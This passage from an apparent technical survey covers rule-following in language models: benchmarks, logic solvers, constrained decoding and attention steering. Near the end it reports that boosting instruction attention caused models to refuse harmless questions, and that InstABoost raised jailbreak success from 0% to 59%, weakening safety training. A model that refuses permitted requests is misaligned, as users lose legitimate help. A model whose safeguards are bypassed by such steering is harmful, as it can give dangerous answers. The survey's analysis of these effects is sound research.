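| Baggage, GPT-4o | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Baggage, o1-preview | 54 | 37 | 21 |
| NBA, GPT-4o | 40 | 26 | 24 |
| NBA, o1-preview | 44 | 47 | 24 |
| Tax, GPT-4o | 42 | 7 | 0 |
| Tax, o1-preview | 72 | 28 | 19 |

The success rate on individual rules is much higher than these scores. On the middle level of tax problems, GPT-4o used 95.7% of the rules it needed and correctly applied 95.1% of those it used, but only 7% of its final amounts were right, because one wrong line on a tax form carries through to the total.

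Models most often left out rules that apply only in certain cases. One bag in the test weighed 98 pounds and measured 64 inches in total. The policy charges an extra $200 for a bag over 70 pounds and $30 for one over 62 inches, but only the higher fee when both apply. The model added the two fees and got $230. In the NBA problems, models also confused similar rules that apply to different teams, such as two salary exceptions, one of which is only for teams below the salary cap.

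RuleArena also separates the effect of irrelevant rules from the effect of a long prompt. When Zhou, Hua and colleagues added tax forms that contained only zeros, accuracy fell sharply for every model. An equal amount of meaningless text made little difference. So the irrelevant rules themselves seem to lower accuracy, which suggests that developers should leave out rules that can't apply to the case.

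### How well current models do

Newer models score far higher on the same tax problems. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) tested three of the smaller models of late 2026 on all 300 problems. GPT-6 Luna answered 80% correctly, Claude Haiku 5.5 70% and Gemma 4 31B 65%. o1-preview had averaged about 40% across the three levels.

The true scores are higher still, because some of the benchmark's answers were wrong. On one line of the tax form, the filer must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number. The program that generated the answer key skipped this step, so 27 of the 300 answers were wrong and models lost marks for following the rule. With the key corrected, GPT-6 Luna scored 87%, Haiku 5.5 75% and Gemma 73%.

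Current models do much worse when the rules and facts are scattered. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) spread each of 240 problems over a folder of files, such as tax records and database logs, which an agent could search and analyse with code. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest averages, with 62.5 out of 100 for identifying the relevant rules, 60.4 for applying rules supplied to it, and 55.3 for doing both together. The last two scores understate plain accuracy, because only correct answers earned points and they lost some for flawed reasoning. The paper did not test GPT-6 Astra, which helped to build the tasks, or any Claude model, so the best current scores may be higher.

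Scores fell sharply as the number of rules grew. On the combined task, the average score across all models fell from 76.5 for problems with at most three rules to 23.6 for those with fourteen or more. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.9 on tax problems but 25.5 on those about PostgreSQL, a database system, which had the most rules on average.

Models make errors both in choosing rules and in applying them. In 54.9% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, the first decisive error was choosing the wrong set of rules, even though the agent had the evidence it needed. Yet supplying the correct rules raised its score by only about five points. Many of these problems probably contain a second obstacle, such as a fact that is easy to misread, that stops a model even when it has the right rules. *RuleWeaver* (2026) also reports incomplete selection with 200 rules. The best model found 72.9% of the relevant rules when they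 came from one source and 62.5% when they came from several.

### Handing the deduction to a solver

If models make mistakes when they combine rules, a program can do the combining. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, divide the work into three steps, which the 98-pound bag can illustrate:

1. The model translates the problem into a formal language. The facts become $\text{weight} = 98$ and $\text{size} = 64$. The rules become "if $\text{weight} > 70$, then $\text{overweight} = 200$", "if $\text{size} > 62$, then $\text{oversize} = 30$" and $\text{fee} = \max(\text{overweight}, \text{oversize})$.
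2. A solver, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules of logic, derives everything that follows. Both conditions hold, so $\text{fee} = \max(200, 30) = 200$.
3. The model or a simple script turns the result back into a sentence.

The solver produces the answer, whereas a checker can only accept or reject a finished one. Pan and colleagues use a different solver for each kind of problem. Pyke chains if-then rules, Prover9 proves statements in first-order logic, python-constraint searches for values that satisfy given conditions, and Z3 handles more general mixtures of logic and arithmetic. The model learns each formal language from instructions and a few sample translations in the prompt, so an expert has to write these, but the model needs no further training.

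If the formal version of a problem doesn't run, Logic-LM gives the solver's error message to the model, which tries again. In tests with 2023 models on five sets of logic problems, Logic-LM improved on direct answers by an average of 39.2% and on chain of thought by 18.4%. Its advantage grew with the number of reasoning steps.

Later systems mostly try to improve the translation. LINC generates several translations of each problem and takes a majority vote over the results (described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) adds a step that picks the solver for each problem. The choice of solver matters because translation quality differs between solvers and is closely tied to accuracy, according to Lam and colleagues' comparison of Z3, Pyke and Prover9 (summarised in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*,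 2026).

Nair and colleagues have Claude Opus 4.7 translate the whole policy into a logic program once, so the model that handles each query only has to extract the facts. A person can inspect and correct the program before anyone relies on it.

### What the solver guarantees

A solver guarantees that its answer follows from the program it runs, but not that the program matches the policy. If the translation in the example had added the two surcharges instead of taking the higher one, the solver would have derived 230 dollars without any error message. Repairing programs from error messages therefore catches syntax errors but not misreadings of the rule.

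Most of the failures in Nair and colleagues' tax results probably came from the translated rules, which all four models shared. Their method answered exactly 31% of RuleArena's tax problems correctly with each of the four models that extracted the facts, from an 8-billion-parameter Granite model to gpt-oss-120b, and the scores also matched at every level of difficulty. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same number of extraction mistakes. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translated policies have gaps. The errors in the answer key affect only 9% of the problems, so they can't account for most of the failures.

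Models can also record the facts of a query incorrectly, and a solver does not check whether the values it receives are plausible. In one baggage query, Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan as a US domestic route, so the solver applied the wrong fees. In a tax query, Granite copied $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final result by $1,956.

Sometimes the policy is ambiguous. For 94 of the 300 baggage problems, Nair and colleagues' solver returned two or three different answers, because the policy doesn't specify which of several bags travels free. They added an instruction to choose the cheapest. The solver exposed an ambiguity that a model answering in words might have missed, but Xiao and Cai point out that adding such an instruction changes the task.

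A program can give a correct answer even when its rules are wrong. Xiao and Cai found a tax program that should have granted one exemption of 2,000 dollars to a taxpayer and another to her father. It counted the father twice and left the taxpayer out, but the errors cancelled out and the total was still 4,000 dollars. The program would fail for a taxpayer with no dependants, so a developer needs to test a translated policy on varied cases and read the rules as well as the results.

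### Keeping the facts in an external memory

Another way to divide the work is to leave the deduction to the model and keep the known facts outside it, in a symbolic working memory that stores them in a fixed format. A program compares these facts with the conditions of the rules and selects a rule that could apply. The model applies the rule, and the program adds the conclusion to the memory or replaces a fact that is no longer true. The cycle repeats until the question is answered.

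One RuleTrek problem shows the kind of mistake this could prevent. In a game, a protective ward works once and is then used up. GPT-6.1 Sol tracked the change and solved the problem in 34 steps. Qwen3.8 Flash found the same rule but continued to treat the ward as active, and reached a wrong answer after 57 steps. A store in which "used up" had replaced "active" would have given the later steps the right fact. But Yuan and colleagues did not test such a store, and it would have helped only if the model had noticed the change.

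Errors in stored results can also lead models to wrong answers. Xiao and Cai asked models how much of a couple's property would remain unprotected from creditors, and gave them intermediate amounts from a benchmark, some of which were too low. With these amounts, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 50 of the 69 problems, GPT-6 Luna 66 and Gemma 4 31B 65. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 68 when the amounts were corrected, and all three models solved all 69 when they did the intermediate steps themselves. Stored results may add more risk than help on problems that a model can already solve.

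### Reasoning in words or with a solver

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest direct comparison of the two approaches. Models either answered in words or translated the rules and the facts of each case into Prolog, a logic programming language. The table shows results on the hardest cases for two models from 2025. The first two tasks use accuracy. The last two have yes-or-no answers and use macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives both answers equal weight.

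| Task | Model | In words | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Baggage fees | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Tax owed | o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Tax owed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Claims about tax | o3 | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
| Claims about tax | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Housing law | o3 | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
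| Housing law | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

Neither approach is better on every task. Programs did extremely well on baggage fees, but only when the prompt contained sample programs. Answers in words were clearly better for judging claims about tax. Each task had only 30 to 80 hard cases, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports more generally that solvers help when a problem requires many rounds of trying a value and backtracking, while chain of thought is better for short deductions and for those that rely on unstated knowledge.

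Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, and found that the main type of error in the programs differed by task. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. For tax owed, wrong facts were the most common error, at 42–52%. For baggage fees, at least 75% of the errors were numerical. Numerical errors can occur even though a solver does the arithmetic, because the solver only evaluates the formula that the model wrote.

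Some programs don't run, which leaves those cases without an answer. A model that reasons in words nearly always gives an answer, but more of its answers are wrong. A developer can see when a program fails to run and send that case to a person or another method.

Whether a solver saves tokens depends on how long the rules are and whether the model must reread them for each case. Nair and colleagues translate the policy once, which cut the average NBA query from about 21,800 tokens to 2,900 and the average tax query from 9,800 to 4,100. For a short workplace policy, their method nearly doubled the total, from about 500 tokens to 975. It also performed no better there, because a model still has to judge whether a message breaks such a rule. Dou and colleagues' approach saves no input tokens, since the model reads the full rules again for every case.

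Nair and colleagues' accuracy figures somewhat overstate the solver's advantage, because the prompted answers on RuleArena averaged just 25 to 67 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written working. On baggage fees, the solver reached 94–100% accuracy with the three larger models, while the same models never exceeded 38% with the policy in the prompt. The solver was also much less sensitive to rewording. When gpt-oss-120b extracted the facts, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98% on reworded queries.

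When modern models have room to reason in words, they close much of the gap and in places reverse it. On the same 300 tax problems where Nair and colleagues' solver scored 31%, the three smaller models that Xiao and Cai tested scored 65–80% in words, before any correction to the answer key. Nair and colleagues required an exact match while Xiao and Cai kept RuleArena's own tolerance, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. On another set of 96 tax calculations, the same three models scored 8 or 9 under a faulty scoring program that deleted decimal points, and 87 to 91 after Xiao and Cai repaired it. That test accepts answers within about 10% of the right amount, so it doesn't show that models can replace exact calculation when the answer must be correct to the dollar.

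## Can a rule be enforced while the output is being written?

Constrained decoding needs a much simpler program than a solver, which derives the answer itself. The program only keeps the text in a permitted form while the model generates it. This guarantees that the output follows rules about form, which no prompt can do, but it can also change the content of a reply in unintended ways.

### From a written rule to a mask

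One pattern covers rules 1 to 3 of the running example. It is any number of characters other than capital letters and commas, followed by "Hope this helps!". Programmers write this pattern as the regular expression `[^A-Z,]*Hope this helps!`. Enforcing it takes four steps.

1. A program compiles the pattern into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a table showing which character leads from one state to another. This one has 17 states. State 0 is the body of the reply, and ordinary lowercase text leads back to it. The only capital letter with an entry there is H, which leads to state 1. From then on, each state accepts only the next character of the closing phrase. State 16 comes after the exclamation mark, and the reply may end only there.
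2. Models generate tokens, not single characters, so the program runs every token in the vocabulary through the table and stores the results. From state 0, " lease" leads back to state 0, "Hope" leads to state 4, and ", and" leads nowhere, so it's forbidden.
3. Before each choice, the program looks up the current state and masks the forbidden tokens.
4. The model picks a token, the program moves to the matching state, and the cycle repeats.

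Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masking step as

$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s \mid s_{<t})$$

where $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of tokens allowed after the text so far. $Z_t$ is the share of the model's probability that falls on allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities sum to one again.

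Outlines, a widely used library, does this for JSON schemas, which list the fields and value types that a JSON answer must contain (*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026)). Formats that allow brackets inside brackets to any depth need a grammar instead, because a finite automaton can't count an unlimited number of open brackets. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, a program that takes the grammar and the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next.

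Tokens and grammar symbols often have different boundaries, which makes masking harder in practice. A poorly designed program might accept "Hope" only as four single-letter tokens, a very unusual sequence for the model. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy. Masking also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Some providers now run the mask on their own servers, though often only for JSON.

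### What a mask cannot express

Rule 4 has no such pattern. The automaton processes only the characters of the reply, and no set of characters separates legal advice from everything else. Banning the word "sue" would block a definition of the term but still allow "take your landlord to court".

A developer can still split the rule into a judgement and an action. The pattern could require every reply to begin with "legal advice: yes" or "legal advice: no", and allow only the refusal after "yes". The mask would then guarantee that the action matches the judgement, but the model would still make the judgement.

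Even for rules 1 to 3, the mask doesn't guarantee a sensible or complete reply. Gibberish can fit the pattern, and the mask never forces the model to begin the closing phrase, so a reply can reach its token limit while still in state 0. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), applying masks to six open models raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%. Answers that ran out of tokens are a likely reason the share didn't reach 100%.

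### How masking distorts the text

A mask blocks a token only if no valid ending could follow it. It ignores how unlikely a valid ending has become. Suppose a reply can begin with A, which has probability 0.9, or B, which has probability 0.1. After A, the model would produce a valid ending only 1% of the time, and after B, 90% of the time. Both openings can still lead to a valid text, so the mask blocks neither and the model picks A 90% of the time. But among the valid replies that the model would write without a mask, the share that begin with A is only

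$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 9\%$$

The second figure is the right target if the aim is to enforce the rule and change nothing else. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines this target as the distribution in which any two valid texts keep their relative probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking doesn't preserve them, because it divides each text's probability by the product of its $Z_t$ values. Here, masking divides the probability of the valid ending after A by 0.01 and that of the valid ending after B by 0.9. Masking therefore gives the biggest boost to the texts that the model was least likely to finish in the permitted form.

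A plain mask can produce strange prose. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". A plain mask produced a garbled fragment about a suspect's silhouette, with the phrase added at the end. Their method, Ctrl-G, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### Repairing the distortion

The simplest fix is rejection sampling, which generates complete replies without a mask and discards the invalid ones. The remaining replies follow exactly the right distribution. But if a share $Z$ of replies is valid, each accepted reply takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, or about ten in the toy case and a thousand if only one reply in a thousand is valid. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion in return for much less computation.

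*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ASAp, an algorithm that starts as ordinary masking and learns from its own earlier samples. In the toy case, it would probably begin with A, find that nearly all of the model's probability after A falls on forbidden endings, and lower A's score for the next attempt. With more samples, the choices approach the correct 9%. Park and colleagues report that ASAp's outputs are often more probable under the original model than those of ordinary masking. The method needs no trained helper, but it must sample repeatedly from the same prompt, so it helps little when a user wants one quick reply.

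Sequential Monte Carlo steering works on several unfinished replies at once. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each reply by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the reply's weight by $Z_t$, and by the result of any slower check, such as running the unfinished program.
3. Resample the replies in proportion to their weights, which drops weak ones and copies strong ones.

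Suppose nine of ten replies begin with A and one begins with B. After the next token, each A reply has a weight of 0.01 and the B reply has a weight of 0.9. Together, the A replies hold $0.09/0.99$, or about 9%, of the total weight, which is the correct share.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with ten parallel replies. They used Llama 3 70B for data science and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models for the other three. The scores are accuracies between 0 and 1, except for molecule design, where the score measures how much the result resembles a drug.

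| Task | No constraint | Mask only | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Molecule design | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Data science code | 0.21 | not used | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from the slower checks, and correcting the distortion alone brought only modest gains. The planning check also simulated a known correct plan for each problem, and the data science check ran the supplied test cases, so those two results depend on labels. The database check only compared column names with the database's own tables, and its gain was much smaller. The method needs no trained helper, but someone has to write a useful check.

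Ctrl-G looks ahead instead. Ideally, the program would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule. Calculating that chance with the language model would mean summing over an astronomical number of possible continuations. Zhang, Kung and colleagues therefore train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model in which each token depends only on a hidden state, and each hidden state only on the one before. They then sample from

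$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{rule}) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot p_{\text{HMM}}(\text{rule} \mid x_{\le t})$$

The second factor is quick to compute. The program works backwards from the last position and calculates the probability that the text will end in an accepting state for every pair of hidden state and automaton state. In the running example, this should make the H of "Hope" more likely as the reply nears its maximum length, which fixes the problem of replies that never reach the closing phrase.

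Ctrl-G is the only one of these three repairs that needs a trained helper. The helper learns from samples of the language model's own output, so it needs no human labels, and the same helper works for any rule that an automaton can express. A poor helper makes the text less natural but doesn't break the guarantee. When Zhang, Kung and colleagues applied Ctrl-G to GPT-2 Large, every output contained the required keywords, compared with 47% for FUDGE, an earlier method that uses a trained classifier.

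### Amplifying a rule

Rules that no automaton can express still affect the model's scores when they are in the prompt, and a program can exaggerate that effect. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run the model twice for each token, once with some context $C$ and once without it, and combine the scores:

$$\text{score}_\lambda(x) = (1+\lambda)\,\text{LLM}(x \mid C, P) - \lambda\,\text{LLM}(x \mid P)$$

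Here $P$ is the rest of the prompt. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary prompting, $\lambda = -1$ removes the context, and positive values amplify it.

In the earlier example, an instruction lowers a comma's logit from 2 to −2. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula lowers it further, to $2 \times (-2) - 2 = -6$, and the comma's probability drops from 3.5% to 0.07%. Over thirty such choices, the chance of at least one comma falls from about two in three to 2%, which is a big improvement but not a guarantee. The formula also amplifies any misreading of the rule, and it does nothing if the rule has no effect on the logits.

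He and colleagues tested personalisation rather than rule-following. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat contexts such as a liking for comedies and asked it to describe unrelated films. Fifteen people rated how personalised the descriptions were, and the ratings rose with $\lambda$ (rank correlation of 0.67). Generation took about twice the usual computation. At $\lambda = 3$, accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6%, and values of 4 or more typically caused numerical problems. He and colleagues note that it's unclear how to control several pieces of context separately, which a list of rules would require.

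Steering-Driven Distribution Alignment, or SDA, sets the strength separately for each request. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, first have the model write an ordinary draft, which GPT-4.1 scores from just above 0 to 100. The score $S$ determines an amplification factor

$$a = 2\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - 100/S}} - 0.5\right)$$

A perfect draft gives $a = 0$, and a draft that scores 50 gives about 0.46. The new scores are

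$$\log P = \log P_2 + k\,a\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

where $P_1$ is the model's distribution without the alignment instruction, $P_2$ is the distribution with it, and $k$ is a fixed setting. This is Context Steering with $\lambda = ka$. SDA then also makes sampling less random wherever the two distributions differ a lot.

Xia and Deng applied SDA to eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They report net win rates (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) of 64.4% for helpfulness, 30% for honesty and 11.5% for harmlessness. The helpfulness and honesty figures exclude comparisons in which the base model produced gibberish. Including those comparisons lowers the figures to about 61% and 28%.

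These numbers don't show how much the amplification adds. The baseline was the same models without the alignment instruction, so part of the gain may come from adding the instruction to the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored both the drafts, to set the amplification strength, and the final answers, which could favour SDA if its scores consistently favour certain kinds of answer. SDA requires no training, but it needs an extra draft, a call to a stronger model and two passes for every token.

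### Generate, check and revise

A developer can also let the model finish, check the reply and ask for another if it breaks a rule. This requires no access to token probabilities. In the running example, a program would check rules 1 to 3 and send the model a message such as "the reply contains two commas", and a second model would check rule 4. The developer needs a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as a fixed refusal, in case no reply passes within that limit.

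The number of attempts depends on how often replies fail. If 60% of replies pass and attempts are independent, a request takes 1.7 attempts on average, and 6.4% of requests still fail after three. In practice, a request that causes one failure is likely to cause another. Rules like number 4 need a model as the checker, which adds a call to every attempt, so even a reply that passes the first time takes two calls.

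The loop works well for simple formatting errors. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to school maths problems could not be parsed. Asking the same model to reformat the faulty answers in a second call improved the scores. Gains are smaller when many rules apply at once, as Vasileva's test of self-correction showed. Model checkers also make mistakes. They can pass legal advice, which leaves rule 4 broken, or reject harmless answers, which wastes calls and may make the assistant refuse too often.

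Checking the output as it is written can greatly reduce the number of replies needed. In three of Loula and colleagues' four tasks, checking and resampling during generation matched or outperformed weighting only finished outputs, with a tenth as many parallel replies.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

The dispute began with Tam and colleagues, who tested five models in 2024 and reported that stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Part of the drop came from the order of the fields. In a task of joining the last letters of several words, every JSON reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before it had done any working. Strict formats did not lower accuracy in classification, and sometimes raised it by limiting the possible answers. Later that year dottxt, the company behind Outlines, objected that the comparison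 between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. Their six open models averaged 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. However, when a mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder.

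The size of the form matters too. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to answer hard maths problems in a long JSON form with fields for the approach, the known values and each checked step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7%, almost the same as in free text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of Haiku's loss came from the token limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON answers. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without any answers being cut off, so the token limit doesn't explain every loss. With a short form that had just one field for reasoning, neither Haiku nor GPT-4o mini lost meaningful accuracy. Fan did not test masks, so these results apply only to asking for a format.

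Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking itself does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning all stay the same. If the correct answer $Y^*$ is allowed, masking changes its probability from $P(Y^*)$ to $P(Y^*)/\prod_t Z_t$, which can't be lower because no $Z_t$ exceeds one. This is consistent with the distortion described earlier. If the valid text that begins with B is the right answer, masking raises its probability only from 9% to 10%, while correct conditioning would raise it to 91%.

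Their experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters generally agree with the proof. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from masks that also used known facts about the answer, for example that it must have exactly four letters. But the proof assumes that the reasoning is already complete, and a mask applied during the reasoning can make it better or worse. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which favours masking.

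*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite in November. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the effect varies so much between models, a developer should compare accuracy with and without the mask on the model they plan to use. Letting the model reason freely before the mask starts is the safer default. In the running example, the comma ban should begin only once the assistant has finished its working.

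## Can a model be made to attend more to a rule?

No mask enforces Rule 4 of the running example, so it depends on the words in the prompt, which tend to lose influence as the text after them grows. Attention steering is meant to restore that influence.

### Why a rule loses influence

Every token the model writes competes with the rule for attention. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens would get $P/(P+t)$ of it after $t$ tokens of answer. A 20-token list of rules would get half the attention after 20 tokens and 5% after 380.

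Real attention is uneven, but the prompt's share of it still falls. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked one attention head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within each turn. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) also describes a decline within long outputs, where the model may start to rely more on its own recent text than on the original task.

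Attention weights are only an indirect sign of influence. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt affects later activations. Pythia and Qwen models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters processed two different prompts followed by the same human-written text. Beyond the first layers, the difference between the two sets of activations shrank roughly as $t^{-0.6}$, where $t$ is the length of the shared text, so ten times as much text left about a quarter of the difference. The difference faded about as fast when the prompts were unrelated sentences as when they differed by a single word.

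Because the text after the prompts was fixed, this experiment doesn't show how a model's own earlier words can help it keep following a rule. In a real answer, a paragraph already in lowercase makes more lowercase likely. "Hope this helps!" has no earlier examples to reinforce it because it appears only once, at the end. That may be why the second task in Mittal's study reduced compliance with requirements about the end of an answer far more than compliance with prohibitions.

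Biasing attention scores towards the prompt removed or even reversed the fading in Xiang's experiments. A mild bias also made models follow instructions better, but they began to repeat the instruction's wording.

### Ways to raise the weight

To steer attention, a developer first marks which tokens of the prompt belong to the rule. Adding a number $b$ to their attention scores multiplies their weights by $M = e^b$ before the softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one. If the rule's tokens had a share $s$ of the attention, their new share is

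$$s' = \frac{Ms}{Ms + 1 - s}$$

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods in this common form. PASTA, by Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the weights of all tokens outside the rule by 0.01 in selected heads, which is equivalent to $M = 100$. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions*, acts in any head of any layer where the rule's share of attention is below a target, and sets $M$ to the target divided by the current share. InstABoost, the paper's own method, applies the same $M$ in every head, whatever the current share.

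The table shows the effect on a head that gives the rule little attention and on one that already gives it a fair amount.

| Rule's share before steering | PASTA | SpotLight, target 10% | InstABoost, $M = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 9% | 17% |
| 15% | 95% | 15% | 64% |

SpotLight ends slightly below its target because the rescaling comes after the multiplication.

### PASTA and the choice of heads

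To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time and scored the model's answers on labelled examples. They then kept only the heads that ranked near the top on every task. On LLaMA-7B, steering 50 to 100 heads worked best. This search takes a lot of computation. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) calculate that with 1,000 examples, the search would take over a million passes through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

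In one of PASTA's tests, the model had to name a person's occupation in JSON. On LLaMA-7B, steering raised the share of valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6% and the share of correct occupations from 54.9% to 85.1%. On GPT-J, valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but correct occupations fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. This is oversteering, where the model follows the rule more often but its answers get worse. LLaMA-7B showed a milder version when the search for attention heads used only the other three tasks, and so needed no labels for the target task. Its valid JSON rose to 88.2%, while correct occupations fell to 49.1%.

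Steering every head of LLaMA-7B gave worse results on this task than no steering. Zhang and colleagues think this amplifies the marked text and weakens the influence of other information the model needs. SpotLight and InstABoost also steer every head and often improve results, perhaps because they use a much smaller $M$.

### SpotLight and InstABoost

SpotLight does not require a search for attention heads. With a target of 10%, it improved IFEval scores on all seven models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The share of prompts for which the model met every constraint rose from 42% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49% to 55% for Qwen2.5 72B. In five-turn conversations, SpotLight cut the average loss of accuracy from 18.2% to 9.3%. Repeating the rules at every turn also reduced the loss for unsteered models, from about 20% to 5% in one comparison, although SpotLight's accuracy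 was still higher.

Oversteering is a particular risk for conditional rules like number 4. *Spotlight Your Instructions* also tested system prompts that told models to refuse harmful requests. Higher targets made models correctly refuse more often, but also made them refuse more harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "blow up" on social media. PASTA made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request in the test. In the running example, a similar failure would be refusing to define "lease".

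Guardieiro and colleagues explain the trade-off with an idealised model in which the instruction competes with the rest of the prompt to determine each token. Suppose one part of the instruction and three parts of the context apply at some step. With $M = 5$, the context's influence would need to be $(5 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 2$ times as strong as before to override the instruction. But the boost also weakens useful context. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked to define art in a sad voice, using SpotLight with a target of 40% made it write about sadness instead of answering the question. With InstABoost, the answer stayed on topic even at $M = 19$.

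Across 15 tasks on that 8-billion-parameter model, InstABoost's benefit depended heavily on the type of task. Compared with the instruction alone, average success rose from 69% to 88% when the model had to express an emotion, and from 86% to 93% when it had to adopt an AI persona. Success on general questions did not change, and a small drop in the toxicity tests was within the margin of error. On jailbreak tasks, which try to get harmful answers out of the model, success rose from 0% to 59%. Attention steering strengthens whatever instruction someone marks, so it can also weaken a model's safety training.

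### DIRECTER and key scaling

PASTA and SpotLight need the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store. DIRECTER, which Kang and Kim published in March 2026, instead changes the keys of the rule's tokens. (They call this activation steering, but it works by redirecting attention.) Multiplying a key by $\alpha$ multiplies its score by the same factor:

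$$k_i' = \alpha k_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{q \cdot k_i'}{\sqrt{d}} = \alpha\,\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Suppose a head divides its attention between a rule token with a score of 1 and another token with a score of 2. The rule token gets $e^1/(e^1 + e^2)$, or 27%. Multiplying its score by $\alpha = 2$ makes the two scores equal and raises its share to 50%. But if its score were −1, doubling it to −2 would lower its share from 4.7% to 1.8%. Scaling up a negative score therefore reduces attention to the rule, whereas adding a positive bias always increases it.

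Kang and Kim set $\alpha$ to 100, which pushes most scores to an extreme. Accuracy was stable for values from 10 to 100,000, so $\alpha$ works more like a switch than a dial. They control the steering strength through the number of layers they steer. After the model has processed the prompt, DIRECTER scales the keys in one layer at a time and ranks the layers by how much this disturbs the activations. For each new token, it then does the following:

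1. Run the model without steering. If the second most likely token has less than half the probability of the first, keep the first and skip the other steps.
2. Scale the rule's keys in all layers and find the new most likely token.
3. Accept that token if its unsteered probability is at least half that of the unsteered favourite.
4. Otherwise, stop steering the less influential half of the layers and try again. If no layers are left, use the unsteered prediction.

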